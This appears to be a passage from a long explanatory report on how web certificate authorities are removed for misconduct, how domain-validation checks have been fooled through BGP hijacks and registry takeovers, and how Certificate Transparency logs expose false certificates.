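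WoSign offered to restrict itself to the Chinese market. Mozilla replied that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) gave the companies' deception as the reason for rejecting certificates dated after 21 October. Google adopted the same cut-off. It also limited which older certificates Chrome would accept, so some customers had about three months before their sites stopped working.

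### TrustCor: suspicion without a false certificate

Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, had found spyware in Android apps and traced it to Measurement Systems, a Panamanian company. In November 2022 he told Mozilla's mailing list that Measurement Systems and TrustCor, a CA trusted on billions of devices, had been registered in Panama a month apart and had the same corporate officers. He also found links between TrustCor and Packet Forensics, which sells interception equipment to governments. TrustCor said it could not read messages sent through its email service, but his tests suggested that they reached its servers unencrypted. He stressed that he had no evidence that TrustCor had ever issued a bad certificate.

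TrustCor's head of operations joined the discussion and acknowledged the shared officers, describing nearly all of them as passive investors. She also confirmed that a test version of the email app had contained the spyware code. Mozilla agreed that nobody had shown any mis-issuance, but decided that a CA with such close ties to a distributor of malware was an unacceptable risk, and that TrustCor offered users too little to justify it. Firefox stopped accepting new TrustCor certificates after 30 November, about three weeks after Reardon's message.

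Mozilla may well have prevented harm, but nobody can tell. If root programmes had to wait for proof of mis-issuance, they could act only after an attack, but without that requirement a CA can lose its business because of its associates.

### Entrust and the removals of 2025

Entrust, an American CA, had issued certificates for more than two decades when Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team told it in March 2024 that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to the company's policies. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) reports that Entrust at first kept issuing certificates with the same fault, argued that the omission had no effect on security, and proposed changing the rule. After much criticism it agreed to revoke the certificates. The rules gave it five days to do so, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of them.

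Omitting the link was a trivial mistake, and browser makers were more worried about how Entrust handled it. Entrust had promised improvements after similar incidents in 2020. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that Entrust's new promises were not meaningfully different from those it had already broken. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures. Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox rejected those issued after 30 November.

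Entrust's chief executive admitted in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024) that the company had given customers extensions that the rules did not allow. Entrust kept some of its customers by vetting applicants for SSL.com, a CA that browsers still trusted, and later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to a year of worrying behaviour and unmet commitments but describes no particular incident, and much of its wording is the same as in the Entrust announcement. The incident reports are public, but readers have to work out which ones Google found decisive, which makes its case much harder to check than Mozilla's against WoSign.

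| CA | Who found the problem | Main evidence | Time to cut-off for new certificates | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Google in 2015, Ayer in 2017 | Unauthorised test certificates, unsupervised partners | 10 months from Ayer's report | Had to replace all certificates by October 2018 |
| WoSign, StartCom | Schrauger, GitHub, Mozilla and Google | False dates, denied purchase | 9 weeks from GitHub's report | Some sites failed in Chrome after about 3 months |
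| TrustCor | Reardon | Ties to a spyware distributor | 3 weeks from Reardon's message | Certificates worked in Firefox until they expired |
| Entrust | Google's Chrome team | Faulty certificates, late revocation, broken promises | 8 months from Google's alert | Certificates worked in browsers until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | Google, citing public incident reports | Repeated compliance failures | 2 months from Google's announcement | Certificates worked in Chrome until they expired |

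### Who pays the CA and who gets hurt

A website owner pays the CA and mostly wants a cheap certificate that never causes trouble. If the CA signs a false certificate, the victims are usually visitors to another website, who have no contract with the CA and have probably never heard of it. Choosing a careful CA does not protect a website owner from careless ones. Customers therefore have little reason to pay more for care, and a CA that revokes certificates on time may lose business to one that grants extensions.

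Symantec faced this pressure with the bank UniCredit, which ran its own intermediate under a Symantec root. UniCredit had no proper audit and repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules. Symantec knew, but gave the bank months to move to another arrangement, and explained to Mozilla that customers were its "top priority". Symantec revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit issued another certificate in breach of their agreement.

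Auditors have a similar problem because the CA chooses and pays them. Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office audited WoSign and missed faults that affected most of the CA's certificates, and Mozilla stopped accepting that office's audits. WoSign said that its domain-checking faults were too technical for most auditors to find. If so, audits are a weak safeguard against such faults.

Dependence on fees doesn't explain everything, though, because Symantec's auditors did report in 2015 that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody was reviewing the system logs. Mozilla received those reports and raised no objection, and its investigators later accepted that they could not fairly punish Symantec for problems it had disclosed at the time. Mozilla plans to require more detailed audit reports from 2027, but someone will have to read them for the change to help.

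### Whether a CA can be too big to remove

When Google proposed to phase out Symantec, it openly cited the company's size as a reason to go slowly. In Firefox's usage data, Symantec certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks, although a few very busy sites inflated that figure. Google argued that removing Symantec at once would expose users to so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them. People would also blame whichever browser acted first. Mozilla considered moving earlier than Google, but Markham (2017) warned that this would mean "leading on compatibility risk".

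Symantec's customers had about 15 months between the final plan and the last deadline, while some of WoSign's had three. Symantec evidently got more time because of its size, and probably better terms. It could also sell a business that still had customers. But it was still removed, so the claim that large CAs cannot be removed is too strong.

The cases differed in more than size. WoSign had lied to investigators, which made removing it quickly easier to justify. Entrust was far smaller than Symantec but still had eight months, because nobody thought its certificates were dangerous. Browser makers can act within hours when a key is open to anyone, as they did in removing eMudhra's weak intermediates.

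Browser makers have also never removed a CA as large as Let's Encrypt. If they had to, hundreds of thousands of popular sites and many more small ones would need another free, automated CA at about the same time. Browser makers might then keep a bad CA for months because removing it would do more harm.

### What made enforcement possible

The CAs had to explain their mistakes in public, and outsiders could compare those explanations with the certificates. Mozilla could therefore test WoSign's account of its dates, and critics could hold Entrust to the promises it made in 2020. In TrustCor's case, the evidence came instead from company registers and the code of an Android app, but TrustCor's answers were also public.

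Only a few organisations needed to act. A CA whose certificates fail in Chrome has little left to sell to public websites, so it can't ignore Google as it might ignore an auditor. Google and Mozilla usually reached similar conclusions, though their deadlines for Entrust were 19 days apart. A participant in Mozilla's discussion asked why the dates differed, since a single date would be easier for website owners to plan for.

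Enforcement worked badly outside browsers. Ayer (2024) examined programs that copy Mozilla's list of roots in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*. Most of the copies could not record a cut-off date, so most programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while others would reject even the old ones that were supposed to keep working. Ayer also pointed out that Firefox's cut-off relied on the date the CA wrote on the certificate, which a dishonest CA could falsify, as WoSign had done. Chrome used timestamps from public logs, a much better defence. Ayer considered a cut-off based on the CA's own date suitable only for retiring a CA that was not an immediate danger.

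Customers also had alternatives, and a website can switch CAs without its visitors noticing. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, which gave StartCom's users a free alternative less than a year before the browsers acted. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that 12.3% of the popular domains that had moved there from another CA came from StartCom, though these moves were not necessarily a response to the scandal. But one former StartCom customer complained during the Symantec debate that other CAs charged over ten times as much and didn't offer the certificates he needed.

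Issuers of credentials for people may be harder to replace. If a national identity office is the only body that can vouch for its citizens, websites would be very reluctant to stop trusting it, because that would lock all of those citizens out.

### Who should choose the trust anchors

The power to remove a CA lies mostly with four American organisations. One of them, Google, also runs a large CA, so it has a commercial interest when it judges its competitors. None of these cases suggests that Google acted to win customers, and in most of them Mozilla reached the same view. Still, a CA that disagrees with a decision cannot appeal to an independent body within this system.

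Kazakhstan tried to get around the browser makers. In 2015 its government announced that internet users would have to install a state root certificate, and it applied to have the root included in Mozilla's store, but Mozilla refused. In July 2019 internet providers in the capital told customers to install a state root by hand. Once customers had installed it, equipment inside the network could present a forged certificate for any website, read the traffic and pass it on. A team led by University of Michigan researchers detected interception of connections to at least 37 domains, including those of Facebook, Google and Twitter.

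The government stopped in August 2019 and called the exercise a test. Google, Mozilla and Apple then blocked the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. A second attempt, in December 2020, ended similarly. Many security researchers welcomed the browser makers' decision to overrule a state and some of their own users' settings, because people had installed the certificate under official pressure.

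### Article 45 and the European Union

The European Union has instead legislated on what browsers must accept. Its regulation on electronic identification and related services, eIDAS, was revised in April 2024. Article 45 of the revised version covers qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which name the person or company legally responsible for a website. National authorities supervise the CAs that issue them.

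EU institutions argued that people should be able to see who they are dealing with online. Chrome and Firefox had stopped showing company names in the address bar in 2019. The institutions also objected that American companies could shut out a European issuer even if it had passed every check required by European law. EU issuers are liable for damage they cause through negligence and can challenge a regulator's decision in court, but a CA that Google removes has no comparable way to challenge its removal. Bitkom's *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a paper from the German digital industry association, similarly argues that EU issuers should not need to be in browser root stores.

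Browser makers and security researchers feared that the law would force browsers to keep trusting unsafe issuers. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (October 2023) called the draft ambiguous and said that browsers' own requirements were in some respects stricter. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) quotes an open letter, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose signatories warned that the security community would not be able to respond quickly to dangerous certificates. One badly run or politically controlled issuer in one member state could expose users everywhere. That state would not need to persuade people to install its root certificate, as Kazakhstan had to, because browsers would be required to accept its issuer.

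This comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, whose issuers are subject to independent supervision and the courts. But DigiNotar showed that even a well-meaning government may want the removal of a failed CA delayed, because its own services depend on that CA.

The final text requires browsers to recognise QWACs and display the identity information in a user-friendly way. But Article 45a lets browsers take precautionary measures if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. They must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser to end the measures. According to the preamble, browsers remain free to choose how they check domain names and encrypt traffic.

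If that last assurance means that browsers can refuse to use a QWAC for encryption, they keep their power to remove CAs, and the law mainly obliges them to display a name. Otherwise, removals like those of TrustCor and Entrust might be difficult to defend, because a supervisor could reasonably decide that neither case involved a breach of security. Nobody had found a false TrustCor certificate, and Entrust's missing links did not endanger anyone.

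European technical standards offer a way to separate encryption from identifying a website's operator. A website can use an ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's root store for encryption, and a QWAC tied to that certificate to name its operator. A dishonest QWAC issuer could then attach a false company name to a site, but that alone would not help anyone intercept the site's traffic.

The Commission's implementing regulation on these certificates, which the software company iGrant.io reproduces in *eIDAS*, applies from 6 January 2027, so it had no enforcement record by December 2026. Bitkom also wants QWACs to appear in CT logs, but only once Europe has its own logs and standards for them.

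## Experiments and attacks on the identity check before a certificate is issued

A CA with secure keys and honest staff will still sign a false certificate if someone deceives it about who controls a domain. Domain validation is meant to prevent this, but it relies on parts of the internet that the CA does not run.

### How the check works

Suppose the operator of shop.example asks a CA for a certificate.

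1. The CA gives the operator a random value to place on the website or in the domain's records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Some CAs have instead emailed a link to an administrator's address at the domain.
2. To find the website, the CA looks up the name in DNS. The root servers point it to the registry, the organisation that runs .example. The registry points it to the shop's own name servers, and these supply the website's numerical address.
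3. The CA sends a request to that address, and a chain of networks passes it along.
4. If the reply contains the random value, the CA concludes that the applicant controls the domain, and signs.

The CA can't require a secure connection for this check, because the shop may be applying for its first certificate. Anyone who can change the DNS answer or intercept the request can therefore supply the random value in the shop's place.

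Intercepting it is easier than one might expect. The internet consists of more than 60,000 separate networks (Sun, Edmundson and colleagues, 2018, *Routing Attacks on Internet Services*). These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP itself cannot check these announcements, so a network can announce somebody else's addresses and receive their traffic.

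### Five CAs and a diverted website

In 2018 Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues at Princeton tried this on real CAs. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* describes a "victim" server in Ohio, which reached the internet through a network in Los Angeles, and an "attacking" server in London, which used an exchange in Amsterdam. The team registered its own domains for the experiment and diverted only addresses it had permission to use, so the experiment did not affect real users.

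The victim's network announced a block of 512 addresses. The attacking server then announced only the half that contained the victim's website. Routers follow the announcement for the narrower block, so after a few minutes traffic from almost everywhere went to the attacking server in London. The researchers asked five leading CAs for a certificate, used the attacking server to answer their checks, and got one from each. No CA had a person look at the request.

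| CA | What the researchers diverted | Time to issue | Estimated resistance to a rival announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | Web traffic | 35 seconds | 89% |
| GoDaddy | Web traffic | Under 10 minutes | 73% |
| Comodo | Email | 51 seconds | 22% |
| Symantec | Email | 6 minutes | 44% |
| GlobalSign | Email | 4 minutes | 59% |

The longer times mostly reflect how long the researchers took to fill in web forms. The last column gives the average chance that the CA's request would still reach the real site in a simulation of a subtler attack, where the attacker announces a block of the same size as the victim's and so attracts only part of the internet's traffic. Let's Encrypt did well because it was well connected to several of the largest networks, which is unrelated to how carefully it checks applicants.

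Announcing a narrower block of addresses takes the real website offline, so its owner will probably notice. The team also tested a less noticeable attack, in which the attacking server kept one working route to the victim and passed on everything except the CA's request, so the site stayed up throughout. The fastest run of this attack took 35 seconds from the false announcement to reading a simulated visitor's encrypted traffic. Diverting traffic to the domain's DNS server also worked.

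To estimate how many real sites were exposed, the researchers examined 1.8 million certificates from 2017. About 72% of the domains were in address blocks large enough for an attacker to announce a smaller block within them. The rest were protected because most networks ignore announcements for fewer than 256 addresses. For the subtler attack, the researchers estimated that it would succeed against half of the domains at least 43% of the time if the attacker picked one of the ten largest CAs at random, and at least 70% of the time if the attacker picked the most easily fooled of the ten. These figures are modelled, and an attacker still needs control of a network's routers, which most criminals lack.

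### Checking from several places

The Princeton team proposed that CAs repeat each check from several places on the internet. If a rival announcement diverted traffic from only part of the network, the results would differ between locations and reveal the attack. Repeating the check does little against a narrower announcement that spreads everywhere, which is the kind the team had used to fool all five CAs. To counter this, the team suggested that CAs delay issuing a certificate when a route is very new, so that an attacker would have to keep up a conspicuous diversion for hours.

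Let's Encrypt introduced checks from several locations in February 2020, and in the first year they covered more than half a billion certificates. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, reports that honest applicants failed about as often as they had when checked from only one location.

Checking control of a domain from several places improved security, but less than one might hope. In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks on domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, including attacks on their DNS servers. The median domain resisted 88% of hijacks, compared with 76% when Let's Encrypt checked from one place. They calculated that resistance would exceed 99% if Let's Encrypt added two locations and required all of them to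 agree, but then one faulty connection could block an honest applicant.

The other CAs took much longer. Tim Hollebeek of DigiCert recommended the Princeton paper to them within days of its presentation, in *BGP attacks on Validation* (Hollebeek, 2018), but the CA/Browser Forum's rule did not take effect until 15 March 2025, more than six years later. By then attackers had used the method many times, according to Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry*, and one attack had caused direct losses of about $2 million. That sum matches the amount stolen from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2022. The exchange's website loaded a script from another server. The thieves diverted that server's traffic, obtained a certificate for it and replaced the script with their own.

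At first the rule required CAs to check from only two extra locations and allowed them to issue a certificate even when these disagreed with the main check. Since September 2025 they have had to refuse to issue one if more than a permitted number disagree. The minimum rose to four extra locations in June 2026 and is due to reach five on 15 December.

### Mistakes in a CA's own software

An attacker does not need to divert anything if the CA's software misreads a correct answer. SSL.com made this kind of mistake, which a researcher reported on Mozilla's bug tracker in April 2025.

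The rules allowed a domain owner to publish a contact email address in DNS. The CA sent a code to that address, and returning the code showed control of the domain that published the record. SSL.com's software also took it as showing control of the domain after the @ sign in the email address. The researcher set up a test domain, listed a personal mailbox at aliyun.com as its contact and returned the code. SSL.com then issued a certificate for aliyun.com, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

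Anyone with a mailbox at an email provider could have obtained a certificate for the provider itself. SSL.com switched off this method and revoked the certificate and ten others affected by the fault. Checking from more locations would not have helped, because every location would have fetched the same genuine record and the software would have drawn the same wrong conclusion from it. A similar fault at WoSign in 2015 let customers add domains they had never proved they controlled.

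Some permitted checks were weak even when the software worked. CAs could look up a domain's owner in WHOIS, a public directory of registrations, and email the contact listed there. In 2024 researchers at the security firm watchTowr paid $20 for an expired domain that once hosted the directory for .mobi domains and that some CAs' systems still queried. The researchers could have listed themselves as the contact for microsoft.mobi, but they stopped before obtaining a certificate. The Forum has since banned the WHOIS method, and Google describes a wider effort to replace such indirect checks with automated ones.

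### Three captured country domains

In September 2026 attackers took over the systems behind three country domains, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed the official DNS records of selected domains and then applied for certificates. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) confirms that they obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. The attackers did this without breaking into Google, and every domain under the three endings was at risk.

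Google did not name the domains. A reporter searched the public Certificate Transparency logs for a small set of Google and YouTube names and found 12 certificates covering seven domains, including google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as. The certificates stood out because, in the records she reviewed, Google's own CA had issued every other certificate for those three domains. Let's Encrypt had issued 11 of the 12 and ZeroSSL one, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). A Let's Encrypt employee confirmed that the CA had issued and revoked certificates for Google and YouTube.

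| Country domain | Date in the logs | Google and YouTube certificates | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 22 September | 2 | 26 September |
| .sl | 25 September | 6 | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 27 September | 4 | 1 October |

The CAs revoked the certificates between about 34 hours and more than six days after they appeared in the logs. Three had been revoked by the end of 26 September, yet Let's Encrypt signed four more the next day for names under .as. Its automated check of google.as did not take into account what had just happened to google.com.gh.

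The Australian news site iTnews counted 32 certificates, a larger total, by comparing the logs with Chrome's block list. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the attackers obtained most of the certificates for each country within about 90 minutes. Cloudflare's CA issued one of them, for a domain connected with another large technology company. Nobody had independently reproduced the count, and it would omit any certificate that Google failed to block.

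Chrome's team first blocked the certificates for Google's own domains and worked with the CAs to revoke them. It then searched the logs and found certificates for other victims' domains, including those of well-known global brands. It blocked these certificates too and contacted the affected organisations where it could. *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services* (Arntz, 2026) quotes Google's warning that "we cannot guarantee that our analysis identified every affected domain". A block in Chrome also does not reliably protect people who use other software.

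### Genuine certificates for impostors

Google had "no reason to believe" that the CAs had done anything wrong. The CAs looked up the records, found the random value where it should have been and signed the certificates. An issuer can therefore follow every rule and still certify an impostor. Its credential is no more reliable than the evidence it accepts at enrolment, when applicants first prove who they are, and that evidence often depends on someone else's records. For example, an office that enrolled people using their birth certificates would depend on the birth register.

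Checking from many locations can't protect against false records at a domain's registry. It works when an attack affects only part of the internet, because a check from somewhere else returns the correct answer and reveals the conflict. But everyone who looks up a name under .gh relies on the .gh registry to find that domain's name servers. If the registry points to the attacker's name servers, a CA will get the same false answer from every location.

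Browser makers and CAs had known about this problem since at least 2017, when attackers broke into the registry of .tg, Togo's country domain, and obtained certificates for google.tg and other names. *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, a discussion Cater started that year on Mozilla's mailing list, includes a statement from Let's Encrypt that it "did not mis-issue" because the checks had succeeded. The statement describes its conduct fairly, but the certificates were still false.

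Comodo's experience in the same incident shows how little a CA can see. It had been rejecting applications for names under gouv.tg, the Togolese government's part of the .tg domain. In late October 2017 these applications suddenly began to pass, and Comodo issued certificates covering around 170 such names. Its representative thought the cause might be the compromised registry or a government setting up many websites, but he could not tell which.

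When a registry is compromised, a CA can at least stop issuing certificates for the names it manages. Let's Encrypt refused all .tg names for two weeks, until the operator confirmed the break-in and said it had fixed the fault. The refusal also kept honest Togolese websites from getting certificates, so CAs have good reason to use this remedy sparingly. One participant in the discussion, Nick Lamb, suggested barring certificates for names under any registry that could not keep its records safe. At the other extreme, he wrote, CAs could accept that google.tg belonged to whoever had most recently persuaded the registry.

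### What CAA records can add

A CAA record, in which a domain owner lists the permitted CAs, is most useful against an attacker who can divert a website's traffic but not its DNS answers. The attacker can no longer try every CA to find the one that is easiest to fool. If the record names only a CA that knows the owner well, the attacker may be unable to get a certificate.

An attacker who hijacks a registry controls the DNS answers, including the CAA record. Cater suggested in 2017 that a CAA record naming Google's own CA might have protected google.tg, but later added that the attacker could have forged the record.

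The CAA record becomes useful again once the owner regains control. CAs may reuse a successful domain check for up to 200 days, so an attacker who passed one in September could request a new certificate months later without passing another. But the CA must still consult the CAA record. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google therefore advised owners to restore a strict record that also names the account allowed to request certificates. An attacker using a different account would then be refused. According to the security writer Ivan Ristić, the Forum has voted to make CAs support these account restrictions from March 2027.

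All of this depends on the CA reading the record correctly and obeying it. In March 2025 Google noticed a surge of certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, several of them for domains whose CAA records appeared to exclude the CA that had signed them. Chunghwa explained in a report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public tracker, that it had been moving customers between two of its own CAs and reusing old evidence of domain control. It revoked every certificate issued during the move. Google's own CA also found a gap in its CAA checks for a special type of certificate, in code its engineers were tidying up, according to the Bugzilla incident report *Google Trust Services*.

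Domain owners can also digitally sign their DNS records with DNSSEC, which lets a CA detect forged answers. The security company Red Sift points out that DNSSEC doesn't protect routing or ordinary web traffic, and recommends combining it with a CAA record that allows only checks based on signed DNS records.

DNSSEC has already limited the damage from one attack. On 17 April 2026 an attacker changed the name servers of eth.limo, a cryptocurrency service (Birge-Lee, 2026, *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*). The attacker did not have the service's DNSSEC key. Systems that checked signatures still had stored copies of the record identifying that key, so they returned an error instead of sending visitors to the attacker. But the registry publishes that record, and an attacker who controls the registry can replace it. The protection then lasts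 only until the stored copies expire, typically within hours or a day.

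## Certificate Transparency: how public logs expose false certificates

Google could search for the certificates that attackers had obtained under .gh, .sl and .as because the CAs had entered them in public logs. No comparable logs existed in 2011. DigiNotar did not know everything its intruders had signed, and domain owners had no way to list the certificates that CAs had issued for their domains.

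Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, engineers at Google, proposed recording every certificate in public audit logs. Langley outlined the plan in *Certificate Transparency*, posted on his blog, ImperialViolet, on 29 November 2011. Websites would send browsers their certificates with proof that these had been logged, and domain owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested.

Langley also listed constraints on the design. The browser could not depend on contacting a third server before it loaded a page, because firewalls and hotel login pages often block such requests. Website operators should have to do almost nothing. The system should eventually cover every site, because even sites under attack had been slow to adopt voluntary protections. He and Laurie gave up an early version in which log signatures expired quickly, because operators would have had to fetch a new proof almost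 every day. That version would have solved revocation, since a log could stop signing for a bad certificate.

### Why the rival ideas lost

In his 2014 *ACM Queue* article *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie explains why Google rejected several competing proposals to repair the CA system. He was defending his own design and judged the proposals by criteria drawn up for Chrome, but most of his objections have held up.

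With key pinning, a website tells browsers in advance which keys or CAs to accept for it. Chrome's built-in pins for Google's sites had exposed the DigiNotar certificate. But if a site loses its key, browsers will refuse the replacement until the pin expires. A long pin can therefore take the site offline for months, while a short one gives little protection. In 2015, browser makers tried a standard that let any site use pinning. Few sites took the risk, and Chrome dropped the feature in 2019.

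Convergence, which the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike presented in 2011, replaced CAs with notaries, servers in different places that reported whether they received the same certificate for a site as the user did. Laurie pointed out that a newly renewed certificate would look like an attack, and that the browser would have to wait for the notaries to answer. CAs later adopted the idea of checking from several places when they validate domains, where a delay of a few seconds matters much less.

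DANE puts a site's key or its permitted CAs in DNS records, signed with DNSSEC. This moves trust from CAs to domain registries, and Laurie thought the registries' security record was considerably worse. The hijacks of September 2026 support his view. In Google's experiments, at least 4% of clients could not fetch DNSSEC records, so a browser that required them would have locked those users out. No major browser uses DANE for websites, but some mail servers use it when connecting to each other.

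CT asked less of everyone. CAs went on issuing certificates as before, and most website owners had nothing to change.

### Chrome makes logging compulsory

*Certificate Transparency*, a draft by Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2012), became RFC 6962, the technical standard for CT, in June 2013. The RFC had only "experimental" status and did not require anyone to log certificates. In a later draft, also titled *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and colleagues (2016) wrote that browsers would eventually refuse unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing CAs" to log them.

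Chrome did this in stages, which Google's *Certificate Transparency* sets out.

| Starting date | Certificates covered | Penalty in Chrome for not logging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Extended Validation, for which the CA checks a company's legal identity | Loss of the special display, with no warning |
| 1 June 2016 | All new certificates from Symantec's roots | Rejection |
| After 30 April 2018 | All new certificates from publicly trusted CAs | Rejection |

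The last stage came later than planned. In *Announcement*, Sleevi (2016) scheduled it for October 2017. In April 2017, in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, Sleevi (2017) postponed it by six months to give other browsers, log operators and companies with their own networks time to prepare. Chrome 68 began enforcing the rule on 24 July 2018, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), a notice for operators of US government websites.

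CAs mostly waited until shortly before the deadline to log their certificates. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, counted what each CA submitted to the logs. Submissions stayed fairly low after the 2016 announcement and then rose sharply, especially from March 2018, weeks before the rule applied. Let's Encrypt only began logging certificates before issuing them that month, at more than two million a day.

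CAs still log certificates mainly because browsers refuse to trust unlogged ones. According to a July 2024 post on the *certificate transparency* mailing list, CAs generally have no compliance obligation to log them. When an Entrust employee asked in 2016 whether a CA could still issue unlogged certificates, Sleevi replied that it could, but that Chrome would not trust them by default.

### How a log proves what it contains

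A log operator could cheat by leaving a certificate out, or by deleting or altering it later. CT uses a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into one short value, so that anyone can detect cheating without the waste of downloading the whole log every day and comparing copies.

The log operator builds the tree from hashes, the short fingerprints that CAs also compute before they sign. CT uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. In a log with eight certificates, for example, the operator hashes each certificate to get *h1* to *h8*, then hashes these values in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one value is left, the root hash.

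```
                  root
               /        \
         h1234            h5678
         /   \            /   \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4  h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here *h34* is the hash of *h3* and *h4* together, *h1234* is the hash of *h12* and *h34*, and so on. Changing one letter in any certificate would change every value above it, including the root. The operator signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as a signed tree head.

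An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the tree. Suppose somebody holds the third certificate and a signed tree head. The operator sends three hashes: *h4*, *h12* and *h5678*. The holder then checks the proof as follows:

1. Hash the certificate to get *h3*.
2. Hash *h3* with *h4* to get *h34*.
3. Hash *h12* with *h34* to get *h1234*.
4. Hash *h1234* with *h5678*, and compare the result with the root in the signed tree head.

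If the two hashes match, the certificate is in the tree. To fake a match for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each additional hash doubles the number of certificates that a proof can cover. A log with eight certificates (2³) needs a proof of three hashes. A log with 2³⁰ certificates, a little over a billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. Downloading the whole log would mean fetching terabytes.

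A consistency proof shows that an operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday and has eight today. The operator sends *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. A checker first hashes *h1234* with *h56*, which must give yesterday's root. The checker then hashes *h56* with *h78* to get *h5678*, and *h1234* with *h5678*, which must give today's root. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first six certificates, no three values could pass both tests.

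### What the browser checks

Laurie and his colleagues first wanted to put an inclusion proof in every certificate. But when a log runs on servers in several places, the servers must all agree before a new certificate can get a position in the tree. After a network failure this might take hours or even days, and CAs would not accept that delay in delivering certificates. So the final design uses a signed promise instead of the proof.

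1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the intended certificate but which browsers will not accept, and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the operator's dated promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the SCTs in the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website.
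4. A visitor's browser checks the signatures on the SCTs against its built-in list of logs.
5. Meanwhile, each log operator adds the entry and publishes a new signed tree head.
6. Monitors download the new entries, check that each log is consistent with its earlier tree heads, and tell domain owners about certificates for their names. Anyone can run a monitor, but most owners use somebody else's.

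Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two SCTs from different operators, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. None of them requests an inclusion proof from a log, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. Requesting one would slow the browser down and reveal to the log operator which site the user was visiting. A browser that enforces CT therefore relies on two operators' promises to publish a certificate, without checking that they have published it.

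### What CT claims

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), another early draft of the standard, states that the logs "do not themselves prevent mis-issue", but that they let interested parties, especially those named in a certificate, detect it. A log accepts any certificate that chains to a root it accepts and does not check whether the applicant controls the name, so an impostor's certificate gets its SCTs as easily as a legitimate one and works in browsers straight away.

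CT gives domain owners a chance to discover false certificates issued for their domains. It protects people only if the visitor's software requires proof that a certificate was logged, someone watches the logs, someone acts on what they find, and each log shows everyone the same tree.

### Programs that never ask for proof

Android has recently adopted CT, but most software other than browsers still does not require SCTs, as the eMudhra case showed. A company can also switch off Chrome's requirement on the machines it manages.

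Laurie expected the programs that check to give "herd immunity" to those that do not. This works against an attacker who presents one certificate to everybody, because the first browser to receive it will either reject it or lead to its publication. An attacker who targets only software updates need not present the certificate to a browser, so browsers' checks do not help. The immunity is also weaker for services that browsers seldom connect to.

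### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Some devices check the server's certificate before sending encrypted queries. An attacker with a false certificate who could intercept the traffic might read those queries or send the devices to the wrong addresses.

From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that they were internal tests in which somebody had entered the wrong address. The certificates also contained names such as test11.hr and ssltest5, most of them unregistered, so Fina evidently had not checked who controlled them.

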